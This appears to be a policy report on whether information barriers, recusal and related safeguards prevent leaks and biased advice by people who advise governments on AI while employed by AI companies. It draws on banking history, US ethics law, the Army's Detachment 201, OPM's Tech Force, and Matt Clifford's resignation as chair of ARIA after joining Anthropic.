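# Do internal information barriers work for people who advise governments on AI while employed by labs?

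## What is an information barrier, and what is it meant to stop?

An information barrier is a set of rules, access controls and monitoring that keeps confidential information in one part of an organisation from reaching another. It is also called an ethical wall, screen, firewall or, in older writing, Chinese wall. Banks use barriers so that staff who advise a company on a merger do not tip off staff who trade its shares. Governments and AI companies now rely on barriers for dual-role advisers, this report's term for people who advise a government on AI, or hold a public post that touches it, while employed by a company with a stake in the outcome.

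In a hypothetical case, Maya runs a testing team at a frontier lab, one of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Her government is writing rules on how labs must test their models before release, and it appoints her to the panel drafting them because few people outside the labs have run such tests. She works for the panel two days a week. The lab still pays her salary and gives her restricted stock units, which are shares that a company promises an employee and delivers in stages for as long as she stays.

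Maya reads the panel's papers, which include the score at which a model will fail, the date the rules take effect, and test results that a rival lab gave the government in confidence. Back at the lab, her manager asks whether the team should hurry its next release. If she tells him the date, or only says that she would hurry in his place, she leaks confidential information from the government to a company with no right to it. It would still be a leak if she let the date slip by accident.

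Later the panel discusses whether the labs or outside testers with full access to the models should run the tests. Maya argues for the labs. She may believe everything she says, but outside testing would delay her employer by months, and her pay depends partly on its share price. If loyalty or money influenced her argument, the government received biased advice, even if no confidential information was shared.

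The two harms run in opposite directions, and either can occur without the other. Maya could guard every document and still slant her advice for a year, or she could advise fairly but reveal confidential information over lunch.

American federal law treats biased advice and leaks as separate wrongs. The ethics principles in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) forbid conflicting financial interests and the misuse of non-public information in consecutive clauses. A criminal statute, *18 USC 208*, addresses bias. It covers "the rendering of advice" as well as decisions, and it binds special government employees, who serve the government for at most 130 days in a year. Leaks fall under a regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), which bars employees from letting non-public information further a private interest, whether through "advice or recommendation" or by knowing unauthorised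 disclosure. If Maya were an American official, her hint that she would hurry would seem to breach that rule. The slip at lunch probably would not, because the disclosure has to be knowing.

### How a barrier works

An information barrier is mostly a set of procedures. Poser (1988), in *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?*, called the "Chinese wall" a metaphor for internal rules that stop one part of a firm from passing certain information to another. British officials' notes on the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (UK Government, 2000) listed its components as "procedures, systems, management and physical separation".

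The parts of an information barrier are easiest to see in a bank, because the NASD (1991), which then oversaw American brokers, and the New York Stock Exchange set out the minimum elements in a joint memorandum to their members. Suppose a bank's merger team learns that a client is about to buy a listed company. The plan is material non-public information, meaning that it is not yet public and would matter to an investor's decision. The bank's own traders could make a great deal of money from it, and they may work a few floors away.

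The bank first seats the merger team away from the sales and trading staff and gives the team separate records and support systems, so that traders cannot overhear the deal or open its files. Even on the merger team's side, only people who need the information for their work receive it.

Next the bank puts the target company on one of two kinds of list. A watch list usually circulates among very few people. Trading in the company's shares continues as normal, but the compliance department, which enforces the firm's own rules, monitors it closely. A restricted list usually goes to the whole firm, and it limits or forbids trading in the shares by the bank and its employees, as well as recommendations to customers. For each entry, the bank must record when it added and removed the company, and which banker can explain the decision. It doesn't have to record the reason, as long as that banker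 can give it to an examiner.

Every information barrier leaves somebody able to see both sides. Compliance staff supervise what passes between the merger team and everyone else, and they also see the trades, so they can notice when the trades begin to match that information. Senior managers usually see both sides too, because they have to know what the whole firm is doing.

Sometimes the merger team needs help from someone on the other side of the barrier. A research analyst may understand the target's industry better than anyone on the team, but just asking her what the company is worth could reveal that a merger is planned. The bank then deliberately tells her about the deal, a step known as a wall-crossing. The bank promptly notifies the compliance or legal department and records her name, her department, the date, the company concerned and who asked for the crossing. From then on, compliance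 monitors her as if she were a temporary member of the merger team.

After trades are made, a reviewer checks those by employees and by the bank itself, signs a record of the review, and investigates any trade that was suspiciously timed or far larger than the employee's usual trades. Employees with accounts at other brokers must have copies of their account statements sent to the bank. Everyone confirms in writing, at least once, that they understand the rules. Later barriers also monitor access to files. The SEC (2012), the American securities regulator, published a staff report on how brokers handle confidential information. A law firm's summary on JD Supra highlighted firms that track which employees have opened confidential files and check who holds key cards and network access to sensitive areas.

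As Poser pointed out, a barrier can serve either of two purposes, to stop information from moving or to give the firm a defence in court. The law ordinarily treats what an employee learns at work as something the employer knows, so a bank whose merger team holds a secret may be liable for a trade by someone who had never heard of it. A barrier can break that link. Under *Chinese walls* (2016), a rule of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), staff on the other side of a barrier are not treated as knowing what it keeps from them, provided the firm takes reasonable steps to keep the barrier effective and to monitor it. A firm can therefore have a good legal reason to build a barrier even if it does little to stop information from moving, so its existence is weak evidence that it works. The same is true of a barrier that an AI lab announces.

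### Where the device came from

Information barriers grew out of American insider-trading law. In the case that opened the subject, as Poser tells it, an employee of the brokerage firm Cady, Roberts also sat on the board of a listed company, and learned at a board meeting that the company was about to cut its dividend. He told a partner at the brokerage, who sold the shares out of several customers' accounts before the news came out. In 1961 the SEC held for the first time that this kind of trading on an organised stock market was illegal. It rejected the partner's argument that he owed it to his customers to use what he knew.

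The first barrier came out of a 1968 settlement between Merrill Lynch and the SEC. Two years earlier, Douglas Aircraft had told Merrill's underwriters, who were preparing to sell a new issue of its debt, that its earnings would fall well short of its forecasts. The underwriters told Merrill's institutional sales staff, who told favoured customers, who promptly sold. Time magazine reported at the time that the SEC's staff had counted 15 such customers. Meanwhile, Merrill was still buying Douglas shares for other customers who knew nothing. To settle the case, without admitting the charges, Merrill agreed to forbid its underwriting staff to pass on such information except to senior executives, the legal department and a few others involved in the offering. The SEC accepted the policy but said it could not promise the policy would be adequate.

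The restricted list came out of a lawsuit in the 1970s. Shearson, Hammill, another broker, had bad news about a client while its salesmen kept recommending the client's shares. When a customer sued, Shearson argued that its barrier had kept the news from the salesmen, but a district court refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The SEC proposed that firms keep the barrier but also stop recommending any company about which they might hold secrets. Because withdrawing a recommendation could alert the market, the SEC advised firms to put a company on the restricted list when they take it on as a client, before they learn any secrets.

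Until 1988, firms set up barriers under legal settlements or as good practice. The *Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988* then required every registered broker and dealer, and every investment adviser, to write, maintain and enforce reasonable safeguards against insider trading. A firm that knowingly or recklessly failed to do so, and thereby contributed to an employee's insider trading, faced a penalty of up to $1 million or three times the profit, whichever was greater. Congress left the design to each firm. The SEC's staff reviewed the results in 1990 and decided against detailed rules for the time being, so the list of minimum elements came in a memorandum from the industry's own regulators.

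At every stage, the problem was information reaching the wrong people. British ministers planning their own rules in 1985 were wary of relying on American-style information barriers to solve any other problem. They wrote that barriers "restrict flows of information and not the conflicts of interest themselves".

### Recusal, divestment and the other remedies

The OECD (2003), in guidelines for its member governments, defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which an official has private interests that could improperly influence how they perform their public duties. The usual remedies differ in which of the two harms they address.

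Recusal means staying out of a discussion or decision because of a conflict. It guards against biased advice, since an absent adviser cannot tilt the result. It guards against leaks only if she also stops receiving the papers, a step the OECD includes among its examples. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest*, American officials who fail to recuse themselves where the statute requires it face criminal penalties. The OECD recommends recusal where a conflict is unlikely to recur often, and suggests moving the official to other duties where the conflict is continuing. The US Office of Government Ethics, in *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, likewise regards recusal as inadequate when the affected work is "central or critical" to the job. Maya's panel exists to write rules that will bind her employer, so she would miss most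 of its work if she left the room whenever the lab's interests came up.

Disclosure means declaring one's interests to a manager or the public. It removes neither harm. It lets the rest of the panel discount what Maya says about outside testing, if they know by how much, but it does nothing to keep the panel's papers from the lab. The OECD stresses that registering an interest does not in itself resolve a conflict.

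Divestment is the sale or other disposal of the conflicting interest. It weakens the financial motive for biased advice and prevents an official from using inside information to profit from her own shares, but she could still leak information to an employer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government*, American law imposes no general duty to divest, though ethics officers can require it in particular cases. Divestment is at best a partial remedy for someone who keeps her job. Maya could sell the shares she already owns, but she cannot ordinarily sell stock units that the lab has yet to deliver, and her salary and next promotion would still come from the lab. A blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what he buys, has a similar limitation, because the Office of Government Ethics treats the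 original holdings as a conflict until the trustee sells them or cuts them below $1,000.

A cooling-off period is a fixed time after leaving one role during which a person may not take up another, or may not use contacts from the first. The OECD (2026) counts controls on jobs after public office among the current ways of resolving conflicts of interest. The delay helps against leaks because secrets become outdated, and it helps against biased advice because a job two years away influences a person less than one that starts immediately. But Maya holds both her roles at the same time, so a cooling-off period could begin only once she gave one of them up.

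Structural separation removes the overlap by forbidding one firm or person to hold both roles. The London Stock Exchange did this, with some exceptions, from at least 1847 until October 1986. A member could be a broker, who dealt for customers, or a jobber, who traded on his own account, but not both. A customer therefore didn't have to wonder whether a broker was recommending a share in order to sell his own. In 1968, a California court took a similar approach to a man who was both an officer of a brokerage firm and a director of a listed company. It held that such a conflict should be "avoided in advance" or ended when it appears, rather than settled by weighing one duty against the other.

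Separation deals with both leaks and biased advice, but it has the greatest drawbacks of the remedies. Under the London exchange's separation rule, brokers could not raise the capital to compete with larger foreign firms. When the exchange dropped the rule, British law introduced information barriers in its place. A government that required separation for AI advisers would have to ask Maya to resign from the lab or decline the seat. If she declined, the panel might have no one who had ever tested a large model.

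### One person on both sides

In the bank, one person knows the secret and another could profit from it. The separate floors, the lists and the crossing log control what passes between them. Maya is in both positions. She reads the government's papers on Tuesday and plans the lab's tests on Wednesday, so there is no communication between two people for a compliance officer to control.

A careful lab would still put a barrier around Maya. She would keep government files on a government laptop, not discuss the panel with colleagues, and take no part in the lab's lobbying. If she followed these rules, they would keep what she learns on the panel from everyone else at the company. They wouldn't stop her from using that knowledge in her own decisions at the lab, or prevent her salary and shares from influencing her advice to the panel.

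Poser observed that a barrier becomes less useful when the same people make the decisions on both sides, as in small securities firms. He repeated a story about a practitioner who claimed to have a wall down the middle of his head, and doubted that British regulators would accept this as a defence. Dual-role advisers ask governments to accept something close to it, usually with recusal added, and psychologists have studied how well people manage such divisions. The record of banks, law firms, auditors and earlier government advisers can be used to test whether a barrier designed to separate people can protect a government when one person holds both roles.

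## Which lab employees advise governments, and what barriers apply to them?

Some real positions resemble Maya's, though few match it exactly. In the United States, AI company employees can serve the government as part-time military officers, as civil servants on leave from their company, or as members of advisory committees. Company executives have sat on advisory committees for decades. The Army began commissioning technology executives in June 2025. That December, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, launched a programme that hires staff on leave from their companies. In Britain, the chair of a government research agency joined Anthropic.

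### What American law requires

The criminal conflict-of-interest statute, *18 USC 208*, forbids a federal employee to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" in which she has a financial interest. It also treats the interests of her spouse, her minor children and any organisation that employs her as her own, so the ban would still apply to a lab employee who sold her shares.

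The ban applies only to a "particular matter." Under the Office of Government Ethics' regulations, the term covers contracts, grants, investigations and rules aimed at a distinct group, such as the developers of large AI models, but not broad policy that affects a large and diverse group of people. A lab employee would have to stay out of work on a rule about testing models before release, but she could lawfully help design a national plan for teaching computing in schools, even if she expected the plan to bring her employer customers.

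Agencies can also waive the ban. The official who appointed the employee may decide in writing that her interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. For a special government employee on an advisory committee, the official can instead certify that the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. That test is much easier to pass when few people outside the labs know the subject, because the shortage of outside experts is a reason both to appoint a lab employee and to waive the rule for her.

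A separate criminal statute, *18 USC 209*, bars federal employees from accepting a salary, or a supplement to one, from anyone other than the government as compensation for government work. It also bars outsiders from paying it. Congress exempted special government employees and people who serve without pay, so a part-time adviser can keep drawing a company salary.

The regulation on non-public information covers leaks and binds special government employees as well as full-time staff. Like the two statutes, it places the duty on the individual, and none of the three requires an agency to build an information barrier like a bank's. An agency may build one anyway, but outsiders mostly can't tell whether it has.

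### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. The U.S. Army Reserve (2025) described them as part-time senior advisers who would work on "targeted projects". Three more people joined on 10 June 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026).

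| Officer | Joined | Position on joining |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | June 2025 | Chief technology officer, Palantir |
| Andrew Bosworth | June 2025 | Chief technology officer, Meta |
| Kevin Weil | June 2025 | Chief product officer, OpenAI |
| Bob McGrew | June 2025 | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab; formerly chief research officer, OpenAI |
| Dane Knecht | June 2026 | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare |
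| Sam Pullara | June 2026 | Managing director and chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures |
| Serkan Piantino | June 2026 | Co-founder of Facebook AI Research; formerly vice-president of products, Reddit |

Only Bosworth and Weil then worked for companies that built well-known general-purpose models, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT series. McGrew advised Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. Palantir sells data-analysis and AI software, much of it to the military. Cloudflare runs network services for websites, and Sutter Hill is a venture capital firm. By June 2026 the Army called Weil a former OpenAI executive and did not name a new employer.

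The new officers signed eight-year contracts and owe as little as 112 hours of service a year, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). That is fourteen eight-hour days, which Maya would work in seven weeks. Members can serve remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* (2026), so they may not have the physical separation that banks create by putting staff on separate floors.

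The Army's account of its safeguards changed during the first year. On the day of the first ceremony, Colonel Dave Butler, a spokesman for the Army's chief of staff, promised "firewalls" to protect both the Army and the companies but did not describe them. He expected the executives to work on broad subjects such as recruiting technical talent and to stay away from big purchases, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form 'Detachment 201'* (2025).

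Later that month Military.com, in *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), reported that the four would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Department of Defense. Most of the nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides its reporters spoke to liked the idea of putting technical experts in uniform, but nearly all criticised how the Army had done it. Asked about oversight, Army spokesman Steve Warren said the officers were "not making acquisition decisions". Military.com concluded that there was "virtually no systemic oversight" of the potential conflict. OpenAI had announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the ceremony, and Meta had just agreed to pursue military contracts with the weapons company Anduril.

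A bar on acquisition decisions is much narrower than section 208, which also covers recommendations, such as an officer's advice that the Army buy more of what his company sells. Section 208 probably applied to the executives from the start, since American law classes a reserve officer on active duty solely for training as a special government employee. So the Army may have changed its policy after June 2025, or it may only have been slow to describe a duty that already existed.

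Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard said in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (June 2026) that recusal "is mandatory" in any matter affecting members' financial interests. Members file a confidential financial disclosure, OGE Form 450, and take ethics training every year. Lawyers review each task before a member takes it on, and the law bars members from choosing vendors. Howard told Task & Purpose that the three newest officers had no projects yet because the Army was still reviewing their disclosures.

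Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop in a January 2026 interview that Sankar could not work on any AI programme in his reserve role, but had been "very helpful on talent management at the Army level". If the Army applies its recusal rule this way, the rule is strict, because it keeps Sankar out of the field in which his company sells to the Army. It may also defeat the purpose of recruiting an expert.

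The rest of the first cohort's work is harder to judge. Defense One's *'Innovation Corps' tech execs are in training, but don't have assignments yet* (2025) reported that members had no assignments a month after the ceremony. A year on, the U.S. Army credited them with influencing the analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own arsenals and depots, and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. Miller added that they had helped send software developers to operational units and adapt self-driving technology for aerial and maritime robots. Some of these subjects are close to what technology companies sell to the military. The Army has not said which officer worked on which, so an outsider cannot tell whether a legal review kept any of them away from a matter that concerned his employer.

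Nearly all the safeguards the Army has described are meant to prevent biased advice. The Blaze, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported one exception, a rule that members may not share information with their civilian employers. The Army has not explained how it would detect a breach. A lawyer could learn from Sankar's disclosure form that he owns Palantir shares, but not whether he had passed on Army information at a Palantir meeting.

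On 1 July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Defense Department's Inspector General to investigate the appointments to the unit. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Faces Conflict of Interest Questions Over Army Innovation Picks* (2025), the group objected that all four executives had kept their posts in industry. It saw a real risk that they would favour their own interests or, in MeriTalk's words, use "nonpublic government information to benefit their outside employers". The group had no evidence that anyone had done so. The Inspector General does not appear to have published a reply, and almost a year later The Next Web reported only that the group had asked for an investigation. The same article put Sankar's reported holdings of Palantir stock and options at more than $200 million, and the value of one Army contract with Palantir at $823 million.

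The Navy is now copying the model. *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026) reports that Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary of the Navy for manpower, described a new Navy Innovation Unit on a conference panel in November 2026. The unit combines 15 existing reservists who work at Silicon Valley companies with 10 founders and chief executives, whom the Navy is commissioning directly as lieutenant commanders or commanders. About 300 people applied for the 10 places. Kohlmann wanted them to "go run wild within our systems and help us get better" while keeping their private careers. He did not name the companies or describe any information barrier. A barrier would matter more for people with such wide access than for an officer who gives general advice a few days a year.

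### The US Tech Force

OPM launched the Tech Force to place technologists in federal agencies for up to two years. Most places are for early-career engineers, and about 500 engineers were at work by 17 November 2026, half the original target, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM has also been recruiting more than 100 managers from over twenty partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and Anduril, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*.

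Staff from partner companies can take one or two years of unpaid leave to work for an agency on a government salary. They remain formally employed by the company, and their restricted stock units keep vesting, so they receive the promised shares on the original schedule. People who resign ordinarily forfeit any unvested shares.

OPM worried that the shares might count as illegal outside pay under section 209, so it asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. In *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), issued on 3 March, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Lanora Pettit concluded that continued vesting does not in itself break the law.

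She reasons from a hypothetical Company A, a large, publicly traded technology company with a diversified business and some federal contracts. In December 2024 it grants an employee stock units that vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years, on the sole condition that the employee stays. In January 2026 the employee starts a year at an agency that is one of Company A's customers. Four of the twelve instalments would vest during that year.

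Section 209 applies only if the shares are compensation for the government work. The office looks for an "intentional, direct link" between the two, and it uses six factors to find one:

1. whether the company and the agency do substantial business together;
2. whether the employee could influence the government on the company's behalf;
3. whether the company has expressed an intention to pay for government service;
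4. whether the circumstances suggest another motive for the payment;
5. whether people who do not work for the government would also receive it;
6. whether the company distributes it on a basis unrelated to government service.

Pettit considered business dealings and influence together. Company A's contract could be a problem if the agency were small, or if the contract supplied much of the company's revenue. But an employee with no say over the company's interests could do little to help it, and OPM had given reasons to expect that Tech Force members would have none. They would hold posts at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main federal pay scale, and would work on "discrete technology projects" outside policymaking. They would also recuse themselves from any matter affecting their company, so section 208 was not an issue.

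Pettit gave little weight to the company's stated intention, because few companies would announce that they were paying someone for government work. She gave more weight to how Company A treats other staff on leave. If shares also vest for people on medical or parental leave, that is some evidence that the company is not paying for government service. Leave granted for other outside jobs would be better evidence. For this point she relied on a 2022 opinion about Stanford University, which had let a faculty member keep a subsidised mortgage while on leave in government. Stanford had also given extended leave to people who taught in high schools or helped start-ups.

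The timing of the grant also helped. Company A had fixed the number of shares and the dates before anyone discussed government service, and the employee would have received the shares on the same dates by continuing to work at the company. A new grant during the federal job might be illegal, as might a discretionary grant made shortly before or after the company nominated the employee. Pettit advised OPM to have companies make any discretionary grants before they begin choosing nominees. She also warned that health insurance could be a problem if the company paid for it during government leave but not during comparable leave for other work.

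To show that Company A had an innocent motive, Pettit described the stock as a reward for past service and a way to promote "long-term retention". That supports her conclusion under section 209, since a company that wants its engineer back has a reason unrelated to the agency to keep the shares vesting. But the stock also raises a concern about bias, because an engineer whose shares vest during a year in government does better if the share price rises that year, whatever the company's motive in granting them. Her footnote quotes a federal appeals court's remark that such awards "align the employees' financial incentives with those of the company".

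Recusal is therefore the main safeguard, but the office did not examine whether it would work. OPM had asked it to assume that recusal would be in place. Pettit also did not consider two kinds of pay that matter for frontier labs. These are the complicated packages of senior executives and the stock units of start-ups, which often use them to save cash and have less settled policies on leave. OpenAI, a partner company, was not publicly traded when the opinion appeared, and a company whose main business is AI is not diversified in the way Company A is. A lab could still follow the same reasoning, but its lawyers would have to make a new argument from the six factors.

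OPM also told the office that the typical recruit would be "young, relatively inexperienced" and on a standard pay package. But an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the opinion would probably be used mainly for the 100-plus managers, not the early-career engineers. Managers are likely to have more stock and more say in what their teams build or buy, so the assumption about influence is weakest for them.

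Scott Kupor, OPM's director, argued for recruiting this way in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026). He wrote that federal employees make up less than 2% of the American workforce and that the government had wrongly forced people to choose between public and private careers. Nearly everyone OPM wanted from the private sector had substantial deferred pay, he said, and making them forfeit it would be "unworkable", while restructuring it would be complex. He noted that the opinion binds the whole executive branch and promised more exchange programmes based on it. Pettit noted that the reasoning could also apply beyond technology companies.

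Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, objected to the role OPM had asked the office to take on. He told Nextgov/FCW that recruits would advise on technology and AI while holding AI stock, which would have been "a no-go" in the Bush administration. He did not want an ethics lawyer to have to "babysit" them. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was bringing in people who might be beholden to another employer after pushing out thousands of its own technologists.

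Kupor is more convincing than Painter about pay. Stock that a company promised years earlier, on terms that ignore government service, is hard to see as a fee for that service. But his argument does not answer Painter's objection, which would stand even if every share were lawful. One of the programme's aims is to deploy AI in government. Suppose an engineer on leave from OpenAI helps an agency choose a chatbot. She can stay out of any decision about OpenAI's product, but choosing a rival's product also affects OpenAI, and a technical requirement that only some companies can meet may affect it too. She would need to leave the whole project, and if AI procurement were most of her job, she would have little left to do.

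The opinion barely addresses leaks. In a footnote on stock options, Pettit relied on insider-trading law to stop employees buying shares improperly. She did not discuss what information an engineer might bring back to the company after a year inside a customer's systems, because OPM had asked only about pay. The regulation on non-public information applies to the engineer throughout and prohibits tipping off a former teammate, but OPM has not published how agencies will monitor for such tips.

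### Members of advisory committees

An AI company's employee who joins a federal advisory committee falls under one of two sets of rules, depending on how the agency appoints her. If it appoints her for her own expertise, she is normally a special government employee, so Section 208 and the information rule apply, and she has to give her own best judgement. If it appoints her as a representative member, she speaks openly for an outside interest, such as AI developers as a group. She is then not a government employee, so neither rule covers her, and nobody expects her to be impartial. Any duty of confidence has to come from another law or from an agreement she signs with the agency.

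Representatives and experts can be hard to tell apart from outside, because the same person might give the same advice in either role. The rest of the panel would know to discount Maya's argument against outside testing if she sat as a representative. They would have more reason to take it as neutral if she sat as an expert, and the law would use disclosure and recusal to guard against bias.

A federal regulation lets special government employees on advisory committees take part in general matters, such as a rule for a whole industry, even if their employer has a financial interest, as long as the matter would not affect the employer differently from others in its class. The exemption covers salary but not stock. An adviser paid only in cash could help write testing rules for every lab without a waiver, while a colleague who owned a substantial amount of her lab's shares could not. Many lab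 employees hold stock or expect to, so they would often need the waiver. Because there are only a few frontier labs, an agency's lawyers might also have to decide whether a rule would affect one of them more than the others.

Employees of AI companies have sat on government advisory bodies since at least 2021, when President Biden named Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bill Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia to his science council. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to a board on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure. Both men ran companies that the board's advice could affect. The department ended the memberships of its advisory committees in January 2025.

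The European Union puts independent advisers and industry representatives on different bodies. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a scientific panel to advise the regulator on general-purpose models, and the panel's members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models. A separate advisory forum includes industry, academics and civil society groups. Maya could speak for developers on the forum, but she would have to leave the lab to join the scientific panel. The United Nations has looser rules for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and American conflict law does not govern the panel.

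### How many people hold both roles

Very few named people advise a government on AI while employed by a frontier lab. Detachment 201 had two lab employees in June 2025, Bosworth and Weil. A year later, Bosworth was the only member the U.S. Army still listed as working at a company that builds leading general-purpose models. The Army has not said whether he advises it on AI, and he might not if the rule that Miller described for Sankar also applies to him.

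The other programmes may include more lab employees. Some of the 15 Navy reservists could be lab staff, and OpenAI and xAI are both Tech Force partners. But Nextgov/FCW could not establish how many Tech Force members would come on leave from a company, and Kupor's November 2026 total of 500 does not count them separately. The published figures therefore don't show how many lab employees, if any, are in the Tech Force.

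Even for the named officers, the records that would show whether a barrier works are not public. Members of Detachment 201 disclose their finances on a confidential form. The Army has not published its legal reviews of their tasks or a list of each member's recusals, and it has not described any check on what they tell their companies. Waivers are the easiest of these records to get, because section 208 requires agencies to release them on request. They would show where an agency had knowingly let someone with a conflict take part, but not whether the advice was biased.

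## What happened when the chair of a British research agency joined Anthropic?

In September 2026 Matt Clifford joined Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. He was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk science, including AI research. He planned to go on chairing ARIA, but announced his resignation from it five days later. A minister had set out the safeguards for Clifford in writing, whereas the US Army has described its safeguards for Detachment 201 mostly through spokesmen.

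Clifford writes on his website that he led the preparations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit and the design of the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and that ministers asked him in 2024 to draw up an AI action plan. He then advised the Prime Minister on AI until summer 2025. He had left that post about a year before he joined Anthropic, so his case concerns the chair of a public funding body and not a serving adviser on AI policy. He could still have told Anthropic what he learned at ARIA, or steered ARIA's decisions in Anthropic's favour.

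The chair's new post was managing director of international affairs. He would lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America, in a policy team of 70, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* described the job as full-time. The government had advertised the ARIA post at about one day a week for £29,700 a year, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*. Anthropic would therefore have been his main employer, and his work for it would include dealing with the British government, which pays for ARIA.

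### Approval and resignation

The science minister, McDonald (2026), gave the government's account in a letter to MPs dated 18 September. Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July. They used the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies to assess whether safeguards could reduce the conflict enough for him to stay. The code requires board members to declare their private interests and stay out of decisions in which they have a financial stake. In August the interim permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, agreed safeguards. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions "that could be considered to benefit Anthropic", and other measures, which McDonald did not describe, were meant to stop Anthropic gaining from what he learned at ARIA.

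The news became public on 2 September. Anthropic said that Clifford's job would not conflict with his work at ARIA and that he would "recuse himself from any Anthropic-related business at Aria" (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*). This promise is narrower than the one McDonald described. A grant to a start-up that Anthropic hoped to buy could benefit Anthropic without obviously being Anthropic-related business.

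Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government two days later. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November to allow time to find a replacement, and Clifford agreed (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

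Clifford said he resigned because he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that both accounts fit the same facts. Officials had known about the job for five weeks and judged that they could manage the conflict, but in September MPs and the public found out. The episode is good evidence that the August safeguards could not keep public confidence. Because nobody reported a leak or a biased decision, it provides almost no evidence about whether the safeguards would have prevented either.

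Critics objected partly because they feared leaks. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, called it "completely untenable" for an Anthropic executive to chair an agency that holds confidential information about British companies. Anthropic had been buying start-ups, including the biotech firm Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million, and Darling feared that it might want to buy companies whose value and activities Clifford knew about through ARIA. Clifford's job was to deal with governments rather than choose acquisitions, so his knowledge was less likely to influence what Anthropic bought. But a colleague could easily have asked for his opinion of a British company, and even a refusal to comment might have been informative.

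Darling also objected that Anthropic had acquired someone with the phone number of every senior politician who mattered. Clifford's contacts came largely from his earlier government work, so no safeguard at ARIA could have dealt with them. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period. When the former prime minister Rishi Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic, the official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had last had access to government information 14 months earlier, but that it was "hard to demonstrate" that all of it was obsolete. Clifford had been away from Downing Street for nearly as long, but his knowledge of ARIA was current.

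### The safeguards for the interim period

The interim permanent secretary agreed a second, more detailed set of safeguards for Clifford's last two months. McDonald's letter lists five conditions and a reporting requirement, some of which would have been much easier to enforce than others.

The first condition required Clifford to recuse himself from discussions and decisions, including those on funding, that could influence the AI sector in ways that gave Anthropic a "disproportionate benefit". The other directors could see whether he left the room, and the minutes should record it. ARIA's chief executive had to brief the whole board on the arrangements, so the directors knew what to look for. It was harder to know when he should leave. A programme on cheaper computer chips might help every lab equally, or it might help Anthropic most because of plans that only its own staff knew about.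 In the second case, only Clifford could tell that he should leave, and if he stayed, the minutes would show nothing unusual. Because the condition covered only "disproportionate" benefit, he could also take part in decisions that helped all the labs alike. American law makes a similar allowance for members of advisory committees whose conflict comes only from their employer.

The second condition was that Clifford should not use information from ARIA to Anthropic's advantage, and should keep sensitive government information confidential. ARIA also had to ensure that nobody shared sensitive information about the AI sector or Anthropic inappropriately. ARIA could enforce its own part by leaving him off the circulation list for certain papers, and the list would be a record. If he had forwarded a document, ARIA's email system might have kept a trace. A remark in an Anthropic meeting would leave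 no record at ARIA, and the only witnesses would be colleagues who stood to gain from it. If he made a better decision at Anthropic because of something he had read at ARIA, nobody would see that he had used the information.

Third, ARIA and Anthropic could not agree any partnership while Clifford was interim chair, and he had to stay away from papers and discussions about possible partnerships. The ban was the strongest safeguard because it did not depend on his judgement. A partnership needs a contract, which ARIA's staff and auditors would see, and rival labs would have a reason to complain about one. But the ban covered only agreements made in those two months, so ARIA could have prepared a partnership without him and signed it on 7 November.

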